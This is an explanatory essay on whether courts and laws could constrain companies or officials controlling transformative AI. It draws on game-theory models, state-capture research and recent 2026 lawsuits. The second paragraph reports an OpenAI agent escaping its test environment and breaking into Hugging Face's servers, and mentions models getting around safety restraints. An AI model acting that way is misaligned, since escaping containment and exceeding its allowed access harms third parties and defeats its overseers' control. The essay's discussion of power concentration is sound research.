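# Can Legal Institutions Constrain Those Who Control Transformative AI?

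## What legal constraint requires and who would have to be constrained

Researchers in law, political economy and AI governance study whether legal institutions can constrain the people who control very capable AI. In the simplest case, a court orders the company that runs the world's strongest AI to stop training its next model, or orders a minister to stop using such a system to watch the population. The order constrains them only if the training or surveillance then stops.

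American courts are already considering requests of roughly this kind. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a county court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). California sued in November over an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from those it considers risky (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

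Officials can be the defendants too. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic called this retaliation for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon argued that the company's restrictions could cause military operations to fail. The courts have split, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco found unlawful retaliation, struck down one designation and blocked the president's government-wide ban on the company. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,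 thinks the full appeals court will probably rehear the case.

### The rule of law in its minimal sense

All these suits invoke the rule of law, under which general, public rules bind everyone, including the most powerful, and independent bodies decide whether someone broke them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) describes the basic demand as being that people in authority act within "a constraining framework of well-established public norms" and not on their own preferences. Legal philosophers usually ask that the norms be general, clear, public, stable and fixed in advance, and that independent courts apply them.

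Some accounts also require respect for private property or human rights. Those additions are controversial, and a definition that included strong property rights would settle part of the argument in favour of whoever owns the AI before anyone had looked at the evidence. The minimal sense is enough for asking whether an order binds, though it allows rules that are general, public and clear but still serve one firm.

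The ideal of the rule of law covers private as well as public power, since ordinary people are supposed to find protection in the courts against both. But a private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is a case for the opposite presumption for the state, that officials may act only where the law expressly authorises them. On that view, if a legislature does nothing about a new AI capability, it leaves companies free to use it but not ministries.

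### The four links

Legal constraint is the machinery that makes the ideal true of a particular actor. It is a working chain with four links:

1. Someone with authority makes a rule that covers the conduct.
2. Someone detects the breach and can prove it.
3. A body that the actor does not control rules on it.
4. Someone carries out the ruling, against the actor's will if necessary.

Suppose a country forbids anyone to run an AI model above a certain capability until outsiders have tested it, and a company called Northgate runs an untested one in its own data centre. Northgate could get away with this in several ways. Its lobbyists may have persuaded the legislature to exempt "internal research", in which case it has broken no law. If there is no exemption, the breach may go undetected because inspectors cannot see into the data centre and the staff have signed confidentiality agreements. If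 an engineer leaks the logs, the case may sit in the courts for six years, by which time Northgate has replaced the model. Even if the court rules within a month, the machines may keep running because the ministry that would have to cut the power relies on the same model to collect taxes. Any one of these failures is enough, even if the other three are avoided. Much the same could happen if a defence ministry were running the model instead.

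If each link held nine times in ten and failures were independent, the whole chain would hold about two times in three. But failures are probably not independent, because an actor with the money to obtain a convenient exemption can also pay for the six years of appeals. Failures are therefore likely to cluster around the richest and best-connected actors, the ones at issue here.

The suits against OpenAI already test the weaker links to some extent. Florida relies on its statute against deceptive and unfair trade practices and California on public nuisance law, both far older than the technology. Much of the evidence comes from the defendant. According to Walker and Lotz, Florida's motion lists episodes in which OpenAI itself says its models got around safety restraints. The motion also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands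 of incidents, when the public knew of dozens. Most of the incidents they had examined were not known to have caused real-world harm. A company that published less would have given the state less evidence, so companies have an incentive to withhold the disclosures the system depends on.

According to the motion in Florida's case, the defendants have publicly endorsed such an order and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". If so, their compliance would show little about enforcement, since an order is hard to enforce only when the defendants oppose it.

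### Who controls the AI, and what they might hold

Transformative AI is AI that can do most of the work that now needs skilled people, with effects on the economy and government comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Capability concentration means that one or a few actors control AI much stronger than what others can use. Either can occur without the other, but the worry is that both will occur together. A monopoly on mediocre AI would not matter much. If everyone could use transformative AI on similar terms, it would be very disruptive but would not obviously put anyone beyond the reach of the courts.

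Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe several ways this concentration could come about. A lab or a country may build up a lead gradually, or quickly if AI systems start improving AI systems. Someone may also take over the strongest systems almost overnight, by hacking, by government order or by force. Access to hardware matters as well as access to models, since a few firms make and own most of the specialised chips. A developer might also become dominant while selling its models to everyone, by keeping nearly all of the economic gain.

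Power may not become this concentrated. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile written for people choosing what to work on, rates the problem among the most pressing in the world but also describes how power might stay spread out. Competition could keep the best models on general sale, the feedback from AI doing AI research could turn out weak, and ordinary regulation could be enough. Even someone who thinks concentration is unlikely can ask whether the law would survive it.

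The law would have to constrain the people who direct strong AI, who could be leaders of AI companies, heads of state, military commanders, or other officials, for instance in an intelligence service. Treating one of these groups as the danger and another as the solution would be a mistake because, as 80,000 Hours points out, tighter government oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

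Power, as Stead and Hobbs define it with a debt to the sociologist Max Weber, is the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over the resistance of others. De facto power is the part of this that comes from money, force or organisation, whatever the law assigns. A company president has no legal authority over a regulator and may still get his way with one. Four resources could give an actor de facto power in excess:

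- Money pays for lawyers, campaigns and lobbying. It could also work less directly. If AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the government would have to discipline the firms it lived on.
- Information is an advantage because a developer knows what its unreleased models can do and a regulator often knows what the developer has told it. Officials may also come to rely on AI advisers that the same developer built, and the advice could lean its way without anyone noticing.
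- Labour is the unfamiliar one. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes about 1.5 million to run Amazon, in 80,000 Hours' figures. Whoever directs a workforce of that size has to persuade people that the work is at least acceptable. An AI workforce might need no persuading. One proposed remedy is law-following AI, meaning AI designed to refuse unlawful actions even when the person it works for orders them.
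- Force belongs in the ordinary case to the state, so a head of state or a general starts with it and a company does not. A company whose systems ran inside the armed forces might acquire some, and at the extreme either kind of actor might attempt a coup.

Courts have long dealt with very wealthy defendants, but they have never faced one with the equivalent of a million skilled employees who never object.

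### Shaping the rules and bending them

Damage to the first link is the hardest to see. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from Hellman and Kaufmann, who studied the post-communist economies for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the World Bank. *State Capture in Transition*, their submission to South Africa's judicial inquiry into corruption, distinguishes administrative corruption from state capture, which people tend to lump together. Administrative corruption is paying officials to bend the application of existing rules, while state capture is shaping the content of laws and policies for private advantage.

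Corruption is administrative when it buys an exception to a rule that stays on the books, whatever the size of the bribe or the rank of the person who takes it. A driver who bribes a policeman to avoid a fine is engaged in administrative corruption, and so is a large firm that pays a politician a fortune to exempt it from a regulation. Northgate would be too if it bribed an inspector to sign a false test certificate, but if it got the legislature to exempt internal research from testing, it would be shaping the rule itself.

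Shaping the law, unlike bending it, leaves no breach for a journalist or a later government to uncover. Even if inspectors, judges and bailiffs all do their jobs honestly, they will still protect the firm that got the rule it wanted.

Hellman and Kaufmann first defined state capture by illicit payments to officials, but they later argued that it "can often be legal", because the people who make the laws also decide which kinds of influence are legal. They give lobbying and campaign finance as examples. An elite with enough influence over a legislature can keep its own methods legal. State capture in the sense that matters for AI therefore includes lawful influence as well as illegal payments.

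This wider sense is harder to apply. Unions and charities lobby too, and a bribe is much easier to recognise than influence that is merely "undue". Hellman and Kaufmann's test is whether a few gain at the expense of the common good, which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever uses it. Still, a definition limited to bribery would probably miss most of what a rich AI company could do, since a firm that can get what it wants lawfully has little reason to bribe anyone.

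Regulatory capture is a regulator's persistent service to the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Regulatory capture is narrower than state capture, which can extend to property law, the courts and the constitution. But an agency often both writes detailed rules and looks for breaches, so capturing it can weaken both functions. Subversion of justice occurs later in the legal process, when someone escapes a penalty through bribery, intimidation, delay, superior legal resources or influence over who judges. Some of these methods are crimes, while others, such as hiring better lawyers than the state can afford, are ordinary.

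### Why oligarchic transitions are the nearest evidence

In the countries Hellman and Kaufmann studied, the private party to corruption was often more powerful than the official, and sometimes more powerful than senior politicians. Older accounts of corruption tend to describe the reverse, an official extorting a private citizen. Such a powerful private party is usually called an oligarch, someone wealthy enough to be an independent force in national politics. An oligarchic transition is a period in which economic power concentrates quickly while the rules governing it are still being written or rewritten.

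After 1989 the former Soviet bloc was distributing property while rewriting the basic rules of its markets and politics, and Hellman and Kaufmann argue that this left it particularly open to capture. Anyone with early influence could get an advantage written into the law and benefit from it for years. Transformative AI could create the same dangerous overlap, with very large fortunes forming while legislatures are still working out what an AI law should contain.

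No one has yet observed transformative AI concentrated in a few hands, so any evidence has to come from other cases. Oligarchic transitions are more useful than long-settled democracies, where the rich mostly made their fortunes under courts and regulators that already worked. They are closer to the hard case, in which people become powerful before such institutions can constrain them. They also turned out differently in countries that started from similar positions, so comparing those countries may show what made the difference.

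The oligarchs and rulers of these periods depended on other people, including soldiers, clerks and senior colleagues, who could refuse to cooperate or turn on them. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken or remove that dependence. The transitions are also mainly evidence about concentrated money and political office, and much weaker evidence about an actor with more skilled labour than the state trying to restrain it.

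## Why powerful actors obey the law at all

Judges rely on other people, such as police, bailiffs and bank clerks, to carry out their orders. A ruler who commands those people, or a company that can outbid the state for them, could in principle ignore a court order. A constitutional duty to comply does not by itself explain why they obey, because someone would have to enforce the constitution too. Economists and political scientists have mostly looked for an explanation in self-interest, asking what a powerful actor would lose by disobeying and who would impose that loss.

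### Law as an agreement on when to resist

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can get away with wronging one group if the others stay passive, but he cannot withstand all of them at once. Limits on his power hold when he expects the groups to resist together, because respecting the limits is then in his own interest.

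Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assign payoffs to this game. The ruler moves first. He can leave groups A and B alone, take from both, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide simultaneously whether to resist. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. A victim loses 6, half of which is wasted. If the ruler takes from only one group, he gives 1 of the remaining 3 to the other. Each cell shows the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order.

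| Ruler's move | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A, shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from B, shares with A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler takes from A. B gets 9 by staying out, 7 by joining A and 8 by resisting alone, so it stays out whatever A does. A then gets 2 by submitting and 1 by resisting, so it submits. B would stay out even without the share, because it would still have 8 for doing nothing.

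If the game is played once, the ruler earns 8 by dividing the groups and only 6 by leaving them alone. The game has three equilibria, or sets of choices that no player would want to change given what the others are doing. In two of them, the ruler takes from one group and neither group resists. In the third, he takes from both, and each submits because it expects the other to. Restraint is not an equilibrium, although it gives the three players the largest total payoff.

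Weingast solves this problem by having the game repeat. Suppose each group resists whenever the ruler takes from either group, and if one group ever fails to resist, the ruler takes from both from then on. If the ruler now offers B a share of what it takes from A, B can accept and have 9 today and 2 in every later period, or resist and have 7 today and 8 in every later period. By resisting, B gives up 2 now and gains 6 in each later period, so B does better to resist if it values the next period at more than a quarter of the present one.

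For this to work, A and B have to agree on what counts as taking. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that a constitution helps citizens coordinate by defining what a transgression is. A court ruling could also help them coordinate, because everyone would learn at once that the ruler has crossed the line. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) applies the idea to algorithmic decisions, arguing that people could resist them together more easily with a legal right to coordinate than if each person could only contest their own case.

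The "ruler" can also be a company. Northgate, the imaginary AI developer, might offer the health ministry its best model at cost and withdraw service from the competition authority. The health ministry would then have a good reason to stay out of the dispute.

Cason and Mui tested the repeated game on 378 students playing for money, and compared them with 144 who had met new partners every round. The rates here leave out the first twenty rounds:

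- With new partners and no communication, leaders took from someone 92.5% of the time. Letting the two responders send each other a private signal of what they intended brought this down to about 75%.
- With lasting groups and no communication, the rate was between 67% and 88%, depending on how the groupings ended.
- With lasting groups and private signals, it was between 44% and 60%.

Repetition alone helped less than Weingast's argument might suggest, because leaders could also remember who had resisted. In a set of eight-round games that settled into a pattern of taking, only the favoured player resisted in the first round in nine cases, and in eight of those the leader made that player the next victim. When the experimenters shuffled the labels so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, favoured players resisted significantly more often.

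Communication worked partly because the leader could not see it. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), a later experiment, found that joint resistance succeeded 58% of the time with free conversation, compared with 15% under more restrictive messaging. A ruler who used AI to read everyone's messages could remove much of this advantage. However, the participants were students with modest sums at stake, and it is unclear how far their behaviour carries over to generals or ministers.

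The historical record is mixed. Weingast's main case is the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which English monarchs accepted limits from Parliament. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) reports critics' evidence that the most important reforms came gradually before the Revolution, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply after it. Cox still defends the Revolution as a turning point, but bases his argument on a different set of reforms.

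Mittal and Weingast find that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. That is a very large exception. One possible reason for it is that, in the game, a group gets protection only if its resistance matters to the ruler or to other groups, and enslaved people had little means of making theirs matter.

Self-enforcing constitutions also seem to be uncommon. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. Apolte (2022), in *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, models how leaders can also coordinate public authorities to act outside the constitution, which is easier where the government has popular support, corruption is common and powers are poorly separated.

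### Courts as insurance against losing office

Most democratic governments lose office through elections rather than revolt. Ginsburg (2002) argues in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* that politicians set up courts that can overrule them as insurance in case they lose office. A party that may soon be in opposition wants somewhere to challenge the next government.

His condition is a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance of losing office, *L* the cost of being out of power with no independent court to turn to, and *K* the cost of having judges who sometimes rule against you. Politicians will choose an independent court if

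*p* × *L* > *K*.

Suppose the court would block policies worth 10 to the government, and that losing office to a rival who controls the judges would mean a loss of 40. The government is then better off with the court if its chance of losing office is above one in four. If it puts that chance at one in twenty, it would reject the court unless the loss would be more than 200, as it might be for a leader who could go to prison.

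A court provides no insurance if one side picks all the judges. Ginsburg notes that if a president can appoint the whole court, nobody has reason to expect it to constrain him. But founders are more willing to accept a court if they trust its judges to stay loyal to them, since this lowers *K*.

Ginsburg's account mainly explains why politicians create a court. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, deals with why they go on tolerating it. Parties that compete over and over can use an independent court to enforce mutual restraint, but he finds that this lasts only under three conditions:

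1. The political system is competitive enough.
2. The court's rulings are moderate enough.
3. The parties dislike risk and care about the future.

The moderation condition gives reason to doubt that judges will take on the strongest actors, because a court that rules too boldly may lose the support that keeps it independent.

France fits the theory well. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle, confident of winning elections, set up a constitutional council that could examine laws only before they took effect, and only at the request of a few office-holders. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, whose own party was small, let minority groups in parliament make these requests too. In Israel, the Supreme Court became more assertive after the late 1970s, when the two main parties began to alternate in power, and politicians from a declining secular elite later gave it explicit power to strike down laws.

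Ginsburg also compared court design in eighteen countries, using data from Eastern Europe. He found that powerful, independent courts went with divided or deadlocked politics, as the insurance theory predicts. If courts were mainly a way for a strong party to reassure weaker ones, they should instead be stronger where one party dominates. Stephenson reports that his own preliminary test supports his hypotheses. But Ginsburg's sample is small, and he measured how courts were designed, not whether anyone obeyed them. His book *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) partly fills this gap by examining Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia, where he finds that constitutional courts came to place real constraints on government.

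The main evidence against the theory comes from countries between democracy and autocracy. Maria Popova argues in *Judges and Politicians* that political competition in such regimes reduces judicial independence, because weak incumbents need obedient courts more than strong ones do. The inequality takes *p* as given, but a government that controls the courts may be able to lower its own chance of losing by disqualifying opponents or shutting down hostile newspapers. A leader with much to fear from losing office therefore has more reason to want the insurance of independent courts, but also more reason to use the courts to stay in power. Which he chooses probably depends on whether he thinks he can get away with bending the courts.

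Similar reasoning applies to companies. A leading AI developer may lose its lead or fall out with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, and then want judges the government does not control.

### When the rich prefer weak protection

*Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (Sonin 2002) uses a model to explain why the Russian oligarchs of the 1990s did not support strong courts, even though they had the most property to protect. If the state protects property badly, people buy their own protection, such as guards, lawyers and friendly officials, which they can also use to take property from others.

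In the model, each person divides his wealth between consumption, productive investment and private protection. Capital then moves from those who bought less protection to those who bought more. The parameter θ measures how strongly protection spending affects this transfer. At θ = 0, the state protects everyone fully, so nobody buys protection and no capital changes hands. As θ rises, people divert more wealth from production to protection, and growth falls.

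Everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on protection, so the rich buy more of it. A person's capital after redistribution is therefore proportional to their wealth raised to the power 1 + θ. If two people have wealth of 4 and 1, the ratio of their capital is 4 to 1 under full public protection (θ = 0). At θ = 1 the ratio is 16 to 1, and the poorer person's share falls from a fifth to a seventeenth.

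A rich person therefore has to weigh a bigger share against a smaller and slower-growing economy. Sonin proves that everyone wants full public protection up to a certain level of wealth, and increasingly weaker protection as their wealth rises beyond it.

Sonin assumes that wealth follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve. The person whose preference decides policy will choose weak protection of property rights only if his log wealth is more than σ + 1/σ standard deviations above the average, where σ measures inequality. That sum is never less than 2, so he has to be among roughly the richest 2.3% of the population. People who are well-off but below this threshold prefer strong legal protection. The danger is a political system that lets a very small group at the top decide, because the economy can then get stuck with high inequality and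 weak property rights.

Windfalls make this problem worse, because connections that protect a factory can also win a share of oil revenue or foreign aid. The larger the windfall, the more people spend on connections and the slower the economy grows. Very large AI profits might have a similar effect, although they have to be produced, unlike the windfall Sonin describes.

The model makes the strong assumptions that nobody can borrow, that every business needs private protection, and that private protection works. In practice, oligarchs also have to defend themselves against each other, and their protection may fail against the state, as it did for the owners of the oil company Yukos.

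Sonin's evidence consists of examples, not a statistical test. The Russian oligarchs rarely clashed while each had his own part of the economy. In 1997 they fought over Svyazinvest, a telecommunications company, and one party, the UNEXIM group, announced that it was fighting for the rule of law. Sonin quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz's observation that the oligarchs asked for the rule of law only once their special influence was fading, which is also what one would expect if courts are insurance.

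### Why asset-strippers may keep opposing the law

Sonin's result depends on a few very rich people having political power. Hoff and Stiglitz, in *After the Big Bang?* (2004), show that the rule of law can fail to emerge even without such people. They were responding to a hope behind Russia's mass privatisation, that new owners would lobby for laws to protect their property. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, said that businessmen who were stealing state property would "become owners and decent administrators of this property".

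In the model, many people control enterprises. None is strong enough to get special treatment from the state, but together they can vote in the rule of law. Each chooses between building up his enterprise and stripping it, which means moving its money somewhere safe and letting the equipment wear out. Building depends on contracts and on keeping the returns, so it pays much better under the rule of law, while stripping pays no better and usually worse. Builders therefore support the rule of law, and strippers are indifferent or opposed. As more people oppose it, it becomes less likely to arrive, which makes stripping more attractive to everyone else.

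Hoff and Stiglitz give a numerical example. Building yields 1 under the rule of law and ¼ without it. Stripping yields somewhere between 0 and 1, depending on the person, with abilities spread evenly across that range. If a fraction *x* of people oppose the rule of law, it arrives with probability (1 − *x*)². The expected return to building is then ¼ + ¾(1 − *x*)², and anyone who can get more than that by stripping will strip. In equilibrium the share of such people has to equal *x*, so

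*x* = ¾ − ¾(1 − *x*)².

There are two solutions, *x* = 0 and *x* = ⅔. If nobody strips, the rule of law is certain and nobody wants to strip, but this outcome is fragile. Suppose a tenth of people start stripping. The probability of the rule of law falls to 81%, and about 14% now prefer to strip. Once they do, about 20% prefer to, and the process continues until two-thirds are stripping and the probability of the rule of law is one in nine. Yet nobody in the example can earn more by stripping than they would have earned by building under the rule of law.

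The freedom to move money abroad makes the rule of law less likely to take hold. Capital flight from Russia averaged more than $15–20 billion a year between 1995 and 2001, and people who had stripped assets at home could keep the proceeds abroad, protected by other countries' courts. People who support the rule of law regardless of their own interest, however, have a multiplied effect, because their support makes it safer for others to build assets rather than strip them.

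The evidence is consistent with the model but does not establish it. In a 1999 survey, 75% of firms in Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova and Ukraine did not trust the legal system to uphold their contracts and property rights. Distrust was nearly 70% in countries that exported a lot of natural resources, which are easy to strip, and 40% in countries that exported little of them. Hoff and Stiglitz warn that the comparison covers only fourteen countries and that the causation could run the other way, since weak law also holds back manufacturing.

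*The Creation of the Rule of Law* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2005), a later version of the argument, adds that 27 transition countries had fairly similar rule-of-law scores in 1996 but had split into two groups by 2004. Most stayed low or got worse, while some reached a good standard. Two stable outcomes would produce that pattern, but so would outside pressure. Eight post-communist countries had to reform their institutions to join the European Union in 2004. Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Treisman also thought Russia's failings were typical of middle-income democracies, but Hoff and Stiglitz disagree.

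### Power that offsets formal reform

Even if a country gets past all this and passes a good law, the law might change little. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008). They distinguish de jure power, which institutions assign, from de facto power, which a group can gain through lobbying, bribery or armed force. A reform such as a wider franchise moves de jure power from an elite to the citizens. The elite then has more reason to invest in de facto power, and because it is small, each member gets enough of the benefit to make contributing worthwhile. The extra investment can partly or completely offset the reform. Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "captured democracy" for the outcome in which elections continue but economic policy still serves the elite.

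Their best-known example is the American South after the Civil War. Formerly enslaved men gained the vote, but landowners kept their land and used violence and new voting restrictions to regain control over black workers. The low-wage plantation economy survived the abolition of slavery.

In this theory, the price of influence matters as much as its existence, because an elite will stop investing when another lawyer or militia costs more than it brings in. If AI made skilled labour very cheap for the actor who controlled it, a new AI law might provoke a much larger response than lawmakers had allowed for.

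### An actor who cannot lose and needs no one

When an actor expects never to lose power and needs nobody's cooperation, the payoffs in Weingast's game change in the column where both groups resist. If the ruler keeps his 12 even then, each group loses 1 by resisting and gains nothing, so both submit and he takes from both. Repeating the game does not help, because the groups have nothing to threaten him with. With a clear constitution, everyone would still know that he had broken it, but they could do nothing about it.

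In the insurance theory, *p* is zero, so the actor gains nothing from an independent court and will accept one only if he loses nothing by it. Ginsburg says that autocrats have no need for judicial review. The actor might well keep courts open, though, with judges he trusts, to settle disputes between other people.

Sonin's model suggests weak protection of property as long as there is something left to take. A powerful actor gains less from weak protection as he comes to own nearly everything, and Hoff and Stiglitz remark that someone who expected to control all the assets would simply want to be sure nobody stole from him. He might then favour strict law for everyone else, but this would not be the rule of law because he would not be bound by it.

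Hoff and Stiglitz's voting model assumes that each person alone has little power, so it does not cover someone who controls transformative AI. But they note that people with enough access to power would always prefer to do without the rule of law. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such an actor could offset any formal reform if acquiring de facto power took few enough resources.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader competing for power can recruit more supporters if he first gives them the means to bring him down. Otherwise they have less reason to trust his promises of rewards, which he will be tempted to break once he has won. An actor who could win without supporters, for instance because AI had replaced soldiers and officials, would not have this reason to accept the constraint.

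These predictions are for the extreme case in which both conditions hold, but one can hold without the other. A president who is sure of re-election has little use for insurance, but he still has to worry about joint resistance if he depends on his generals. A company that needs almost no staff still has a reason to want independent courts if a rival could overtake it next year.

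## How concentrated wealth shapes legislation

Few actors, if any, have such complete power. A company that wants a more lenient rule still has to get it from legislators, who have voters and careers to think about. Wealth gives the company several ways to persuade them.

### How one favour pays for the next

Suppose Northgate's exemption for internal research saves it $200 million a year in testing and delay, while the extra accidents cost the public $300 million, or $3 for each of 100 million adults. Northgate would spend up to $200 million a year to get the exemption, but no adult would sensibly spend more than $3 to stop it. Mancur Olson argued more generally in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose.

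If $20 million is enough to win the exemption, Northgate is $180 million ahead after a year, and the country as a whole is at least $100 million worse off. Northgate might spend the money on bribes to legislators, or lawfully on campaign advertisements, lobbyists and favorable research. The money often buys a dull provision, such as a later starting date or a definition that leaves out one company's product. Northgate can then use part of the gain to defend the exemption and seek another.

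Rulers can also benefit from the rules themselves. Kaufmann's *State Capture Matters* describes a study of Tunisia by Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora, who matched tax records to 220 firms that the state confiscated from President Ben Ali's family after the revolution. They compared the family's business interests with the rules on who could enter each market, and found signs that the rules had served the family.

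In the early 1990s, some post-communist exporters could buy oil or metals at controlled domestic prices and sell them abroad at world prices. They profited from freer trade, but freeing domestic prices too would have ended those profits. According to Hellman and Kaufmann, the winners from partial reform fought to stop further reform. Hellman called the situation, when it lasted, a "partial reform equilibrium".

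In 1868, rival businessmen competed to buy votes in the New York legislature. Cornelius Vanderbilt was trying to buy control of the Erie Railway, and its directors, including Jay Gould, had flooded the market with new shares of doubtful legality. Gould went to Albany, reputedly with half a million dollars, to get a bill legalising the shares, while Vanderbilt's agents paid for votes against it. Both sides also had friendly judges. The Assembly rejected the bill by a wide margin, then passed a similar one by a wider margin after Vanderbilt stopped paying for votes.

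The sums are uncertain because they come largely from hostile contemporaries such as Charles Francis Adams Jr., in *A Chapter of Erie* (1869). But Gould himself later told a state inquiry that he had backed Republicans in Republican districts and Democrats in Democratic ones, because he cared only about the railway. Competition between two rich bidders raised the price of a vote for a while, but it did little for the passengers and small shareholders, who made no bids.

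### What 4,000 firms reported

Bribery of this kind leaves few records, so in late 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development asked companies about it. Interviewers met managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries. Hellman and Kaufmann report in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* that the sample included 125 to 150 firms in most countries, 250 each in Poland and Ukraine, and 550 in Russia. Firms were chosen at random, with quotas for size and ownership.

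The survey asked firms whether private payments to public officials had directly and significantly affected them. It covered payments meant to influence parliament, the executive, the criminal courts, the civil courts, the central bank and political parties. The researchers scored each country by the average share of firms reporting an effect, then used the scores to divide the countries into high-capture and low-capture groups. By the late 1990s, Russia, Ukraine and Azerbaijan were among the most captured. The survey also identified "captor firms", which had made such payments themselves.

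In high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms, while in low-capture countries they had few advantages. But companies overall grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones. On these rough ratios, a captor firm in a high-capture country did much better than other firms there, but perhaps no better than an ordinary firm in a low-capture country. This is close to the prediction of Hoff and Stiglitz's model of asset-stripping, in which people profit from weak law but could have done as well under strong law.

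In high-capture countries, captor firms were also more than five times as likely as other firms to say that their property rights had become more secure. They had bought protection that the state should have given everyone, while the average firm's property was much less secure than in low-capture countries.

*Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann), the main study of the survey, distinguishes capture, in which firms pay officials, from influence without payment. Large old firms with formal ties to the state tended to have inherited influence, and newcomers used capture to compete with them. In AI, too, the firm with the most reason to buy a rule might be the one that is behind. Ordinary bribes to get around existing rules brought firms no specific benefit.

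Among countries reforming their economies at the same pace, those with more civil liberties had much less capture. Countries where governments changed more often made more progress toward competitive markets. Hellman and Kaufmann conclude that competition, both in the economy and for political influence, is among the best protections against capture.

The survey is good evidence that managers in some countries saw buying laws as a normal part of business, but weaker evidence of how much of it happened. Managers may have repeated rumours or hidden their own payments, and those living under a harsh government may have been less willing to talk. The samples were also small. With 125 firms and a true share of 30%, chance alone could easily produce any result between about 22% and 38%, so a country near the dividing line might belong on either side.

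Causation is even harder to establish. A firm that was already growing fast could better afford to pay officials, and one round of interviews cannot show whether the payments led to the growth or the growth led to the payments. With only 22 countries, civil liberties could also reflect some other factor, such as closeness to the European Union. Kaufmann himself says that the link between political competition and low capture does not prove that one caused the other.

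### Counting favours in Russian law

For *Laws for Sale* (2005), Slinko, Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya went through Russian regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000 and recorded which firms got preferential treatment, such as tax breaks and subsidised loans.

They measured a firm's political power each year by its share of the favours given to the region's five most favoured firms. A firm that received 12 of the 20 favours given to those five had a share of 60%. They measured capture of the region by how concentrated the favours were among the five, holding the total number constant, so a region that gave tax breaks to everyone would not count as captured.

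Politically powerful firms performed better in the short and long run. Firms without political power did worse where capture was greater. In more captured regions, small businesses grew less, the government was less able to collect taxes, and a smaller share of public spending went to social needs.

The Russian study found no evidence, however, that capture affected a region's total economic growth. The gains of favoured firms may have offset the losses of others, or the effect may have been too small to detect in a decade of economic turmoil. The 1999 survey did find slower growth in captured economies, but the Russian comparison is probably the fairer test because its regions share a currency and a national government, while countries differ in many more ways.

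The size of the AI economy is therefore an unreliable measure of how good AI law is, because a country could grow quickly while a few companies wrote its rules. The harm would be in how the gains were distributed and in which firms never got started. Researchers could apply the Russian method to AI statutes fairly easily, by listing every exemption, subsidy and capability threshold and working out which companies each one favours.

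### Lawful influence in rich countries

The 1999 survey covered only post-communist countries, and its capture scores counted only payments. Slinko and colleagues looked at a single country. Kaufmann's State Capture Index is an attempt to cover 172 countries from 1996 to 2022, including forms of influence that break no law. It combines 19 variables in three equally weighted parts:

- corruption and lack of independence in the legislature, the high courts, the executive and the media;
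- unequal political access, including undisclosed campaign donations, vote-buying and public spending aimed at favoured groups;
- conditions that make capture easier, measured by general governance scores and by the income and wealth shares of the richest 1% and 0.1%.

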